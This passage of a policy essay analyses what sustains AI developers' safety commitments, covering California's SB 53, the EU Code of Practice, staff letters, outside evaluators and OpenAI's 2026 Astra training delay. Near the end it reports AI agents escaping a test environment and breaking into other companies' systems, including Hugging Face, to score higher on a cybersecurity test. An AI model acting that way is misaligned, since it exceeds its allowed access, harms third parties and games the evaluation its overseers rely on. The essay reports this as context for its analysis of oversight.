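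The evidence therefore favors the view that support for pausing never formed. Competition also mattered, but mainly as a disadvantage that Anthropic expected in the future. The company wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the promise had not been tested by a careless rival.

A pause might have created some of the missing support. Williams and Freund argue that it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have moved others to address the collective action problem. In Stinchcombe's terms, keeping the promise once might have produced the D that made it easier to keep again. The November delay could still have a similar effect, but it is a weaker signal because Anthropic chose its length and no outsider could have shown that the company was obliged to delay even a week.

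## What holds the surviving AI commitments in place?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept its safety framework and its ASL-3 safeguards, and the other developers have kept their frameworks too. Law, staff, customers, outside evaluators and the example of rivals could all help explain why. The test used for Tarn applies to each of these supports. One that would exist even if no company had promised anything is a constant cause, while one that the promises helped to produce may be part of a self-replicating loop.

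### Laws built from company promises

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must also follow it, a duty that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* contrasted with voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they must update the framework at least once a year, or whenever they make a "material modification" to it. Zhu notes that they have thirty days after such a change to publish the new text and a justification.

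The European Union has a similar rule in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the AI Office, the body that supervises them.

Both sets of drafters borrowed from the companies' existing commitments. The press release for SB 53 on the California State Senate's website says that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have made voluntary commitments on safety testing, and that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Brookings, a research institute with no part in the bill, also found that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. In Europe, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) compared the second draft of the Code with the companies' frameworks and found that it contained their core elements.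 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by May 2024, before that draft.

The European drafters also added to what they copied from company frameworks, which critics had called vague and hard to compare. The second draft asked developers to trace the steps by which a model could cause a disaster, to rate risks, where possible, on a scale that worked across companies, and to estimate when the risks might arise. But it let developers decide what level of risk they would find unacceptable.

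California's SB 53 covers many of the same topics as the policies that companies had written for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what those policies shared, including a timetable for tests, internal and external oversight, a procedure for updates, and conditions for halting development when safeguards were not ready. SB 53 has no equivalent of the halting conditions, which were the most burdensome promise on the list.

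Legislators might have acted without any company promises to copy. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have made large AI companies liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, and Newsom vetoed it. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose report mostly repeated the vetoed policies but barely covered liability. SB 53 left liability out and passed. The promises probably did not create the demand for a law, but they influenced which law could pass, because it was harder to call a duty unworkable when several companies already claimed to be carrying it out. Two bills are thin evidence for this, since dropping liability alone may have been enough to win over the governor.

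The law began as part of a loop, since companies' frameworks helped to produce a rule that requires frameworks. It now works as a constant cause, because it applies every year even if nobody at a company still believes in its framework. The requirement will last as long as California enforces it and Congress doesn't override it. Lotz describes a continuing debate in Washington over whether federal law should override state AI rules.

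### What the law leaves to the company

A legal duty to publish a promise and explain changes to it does not set how strong the promise must be. Tarn breaks the law if it skips a test that its framework promises, unless it has first changed "will" to "may" in the framework and published the new text with a reason.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raised this objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that under SB 53 a company could publish a framework that required it to do essentially nothing, and could discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". The group preferred the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which required companies to have reasonable protections. It also said that without mandatory outside checks, California would probably catch only fairly egregious violations.

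The penalties are modest too. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A single maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the company's warning that without the law developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and less than two months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It published the new policy with a long explanation, so the law may have helped keep the retreat public, but did not prevent it.

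The duty to justify changes has not clearly changed how every company behaves. xAI removed the honesty threshold from its framework around the middle of 2026, when the law was already in force, and Zhu found no published account of any of xAI's revisions. Whether xAI had to publish one depends on what counts as a material modification, which the statute does not define. Zhu would also require companies to list every change, because a company can explain the purpose of a revision without mentioning much of what it changed.

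The law may also encourage vagueness. Once a company has to do what its framework promises, ambitious wording carries a legal risk that cautious wording doesn't. This could be one reason three-quarters of the material changes Zhu traced weakened commitments, although many of those changes came before the law.

Anthropic now has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal duties. Zhu found that Anthropic promises there, in nearly the words of the Californian statute, to publish a list of changes, with justifications, within thirty days of a material update. The law is therefore the likely creating cause of that clause as well as its sustaining cause. The document's list of changes covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

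Anthropic's separate compliance framework could weaken the law's effect on its older Responsible Scaling Policy. If the framework is enough to satisfy California, Anthropic has no legal reason to keep promises that appear only in the policy, so something other than the law would have to sustain them.

### Staff who want a slower race

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

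The letter shows that many people inside the companies would like stronger safety measures, but it is weaker evidence that they can hold their employers to particular promises. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and they took their request to Washington. Their employers had little to fear from the letter, since Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and the company endorsed the aim in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

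Staff can also pressure a company by leaving. In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) traces the push for reform that September to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". A public departure can revive faded attention, but it also removes a defender from the meetings where managers decide which promises to keep.

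Recruitment could make staff support for a safety practice self-sustaining. If the practice attracts people to a company, as Amodei says happens at Anthropic, those people have a reason to defend it once they arrive. Moving existing staff into safety work can have a similar effect, because senior people with budgets and unfinished projects are hard to overrule. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had reassigned dozens of engineers and researchers from making models more capable to making them safer and more secure, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior people in its capabilities work. But a company can also reverse these moves, and Google's experience with its weapons pledge shows that staff can lose influence within a few years.

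Employees appear to want more than their companies have promised. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic says it paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse need to improve, so we can't tell how much employees' views affected the decision.

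### Executives who ask for legislation

An executive's conviction is a constant cause that sustains a commitment only while the executive keeps both the conviction and the post. Dario Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026 is more interesting as an attempt to create support for commitments that would not depend on him than as a statement of his conviction.

Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a new model help develop the next, and the government could block training or release. Lotz reports that Amodei wants the law mainly to set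 a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

Anthropic has taken first steps along these lines on its own, such as waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and Amodei hopes to formalize them. Safety frameworks have already gone from company practice to legal duty. If Congress wrote a longer wait into law, Anthropic's voluntary wait would have helped create the rule that sustained it, and competitors would have to follow the rule too.

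This part of the loop is still missing. On the day of the essay, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen point out that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had produced a voluntary accord at the White House, but no new laws or real enforcement.

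Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies in an industry shape its rules in their own favor. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large developer with one family of models can absorb, but the makers of many small custom models can't. Safety advocates, VandeHei and Allen reply, have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. A law can also exempt small companies. SB 53 applies its framework duty only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and how far Sacks's objection holds against a federal law would depend on where Congress set such a threshold.

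If Sacks is right, though, the rules may last longer. Large companies would defend rules that held back their competitors, and the rules would help those companies stay large. This is the kind of power loop Mahoney described. It would favor the rules that burdened newcomers most, and those rules might have little to do with reducing the danger.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving so much to the companies. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public, which it did in November. Even if shareholders don't oppose safety measures, they give executives another reason to consider the cost of a delay.

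### Customers, evaluators and government testers

There is less evidence that customers sustain these commitments than there is for any other support. Amodei thinks customers sometimes reward responsible practices, as recruits do. They do want to know what a model can do, but they would want this information whether or not anyone had promised it. Their demand is therefore a constant cause, and it supports only promises that help sell the product.

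Safeguards can annoy the same customers. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computers against attack. It planned to adjust the checks to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Bing's users had objected to the conversation limit for a similar reason.

Outside evaluators look more promising. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them the kind of access employees have, and by November some had begun work. The White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators who know a company's systems can notice when a safeguard disappears, and each review gives the next one a baseline. The practice could come to sustain itself, provided the company keeps letting evaluators in. For now Anthropic could end the arrangement as freely as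 it started it, so the proposal to require embedded evaluators by law matters.

Some observers can monitor AI companies without being invited. Zhu describes the AI Policy Watchtower, a project of the nonprofit Midas Project that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It depends on companies publishing their policies, and it makes quiet changes a little more embarrassing. This small loop helps sustain the written policies, but it can't show whether anyone is running the tests.

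The US government has also become more involved before AI models are released. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Anthropic's disclosure helped create outside pressure on all developers, though officials might have reacted the same way if they had learned of the model's abilities from another source.

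This probably adds some pressure to test models and have safeguards ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House when it decided to delay Astra, and that an official stressed it had done so voluntarily. A company that expects officials to examine a model has good reason to find the model's faults first. But officials worried about cyberattacks may not care whether the company has followed its own framework on other dangers. Their interest is also a constant cause, and a change of policy could end it.

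### When keeping a promise was expensive

We learn most about a commitment when a company could gain a lot by breaking it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back training it wanted to do. It had revealed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

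| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Paused some training of its newest models, for two weeks in total |
| August 7 | Judged that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework |
| August 18 | Announced that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large run under new security requirements |
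| September 1 | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

A model is at the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

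OpenAI described the delay's effects in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output. Many tasks had to wait until engineers moved them to more isolated systems.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The two-week pause followed the incident and began before OpenAI had made its judgment about Astra, so the incident explains the pause better than the framework does. The framework more plausibly explains the rest of the delay, since its highest cybersecurity level was at issue by then. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, so its managers were not simply carrying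 out an existing rule.

The pressure was also only weeks old. OpenAI released the model on September 3, the day its *Safety overview* (2026) appeared and less than four weeks after the judgment of August 7. It had decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. The episode shows that a framework can influence conduct soon after an alarming incident, but not that it would do so after everyone had forgotten it.

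Anthropic's six-week delay in November followed no incident, but no clause required it. Its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 are better evidence of a commitment that sustains itself, because the policy called for them and no scandal had forced the company to act, but Anthropic found their cost reasonable. None of these cases combines a clause that required the company to stop, a high cost, and no recent incident. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped under all three conditions, that would be much stronger evidence.

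The August work may still have started a utilitarian loop. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Because the isolated systems and the monitoring are already built, protecting the next run should take less work than protecting the one in August. But the loop would have to continue even though a later manager could save computing power on every run by turning the monitoring off.

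### How one company's retreat can lead to another's

Rivals' example can support or undermine a company's promise. After OpenAI's pause, Anthropic disclosed one of its own on August 31. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal one. OpenAI's pause may have encouraged Anthropic's, but Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems, so both companies may have paused because of similar incidents. Embedded evaluators are a better example of imitation, because Anthropic committed to them first and the accord recommended similar steps to the industry later that month.

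The opposite loop begins when a company weakens a promise. Its rivals then lose more by keeping theirs, and they can cite its example if they do the same. Suppose four developers each promise to wait for safeguards. The first drops the promise for its own reasons, the second will drop it once one rival has, the third once two have, and the fourth once three have. The first retreat then ends all four promises. If the second developer instead holds out until two rivals have retreated, only the first promise ends. One company's firmer promise can protect the promises of less committed companies.

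Clauses that depend on rivals' conduct make such a chain possible. Google DeepMind published one in February 2025, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) followed in April. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked OpenAI's change to growing competitive pressure. Anthropic's version 3.0 came in February 2026.

A loop of mutual weakening would produce this sequence, but competition alone could have produced it too. All three companies faced a faster race each year, and each might have loosened its policy even if the others had not. Anthropic's stated reason doesn't show which explanation is right, because it was about rivals that carry on without strong safeguards, and a rival could do that without ever having weakened a promise. Better evidence of a loop would be internal records showing that managers discussed a rival's weaker clause before copying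 it, or a case in which OpenAI relaxed a safeguard and named the competitor that prompted it.

If the loop exists, it has not determined everything the companies do. Meta added many commitments to its framework in 2026. Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold.
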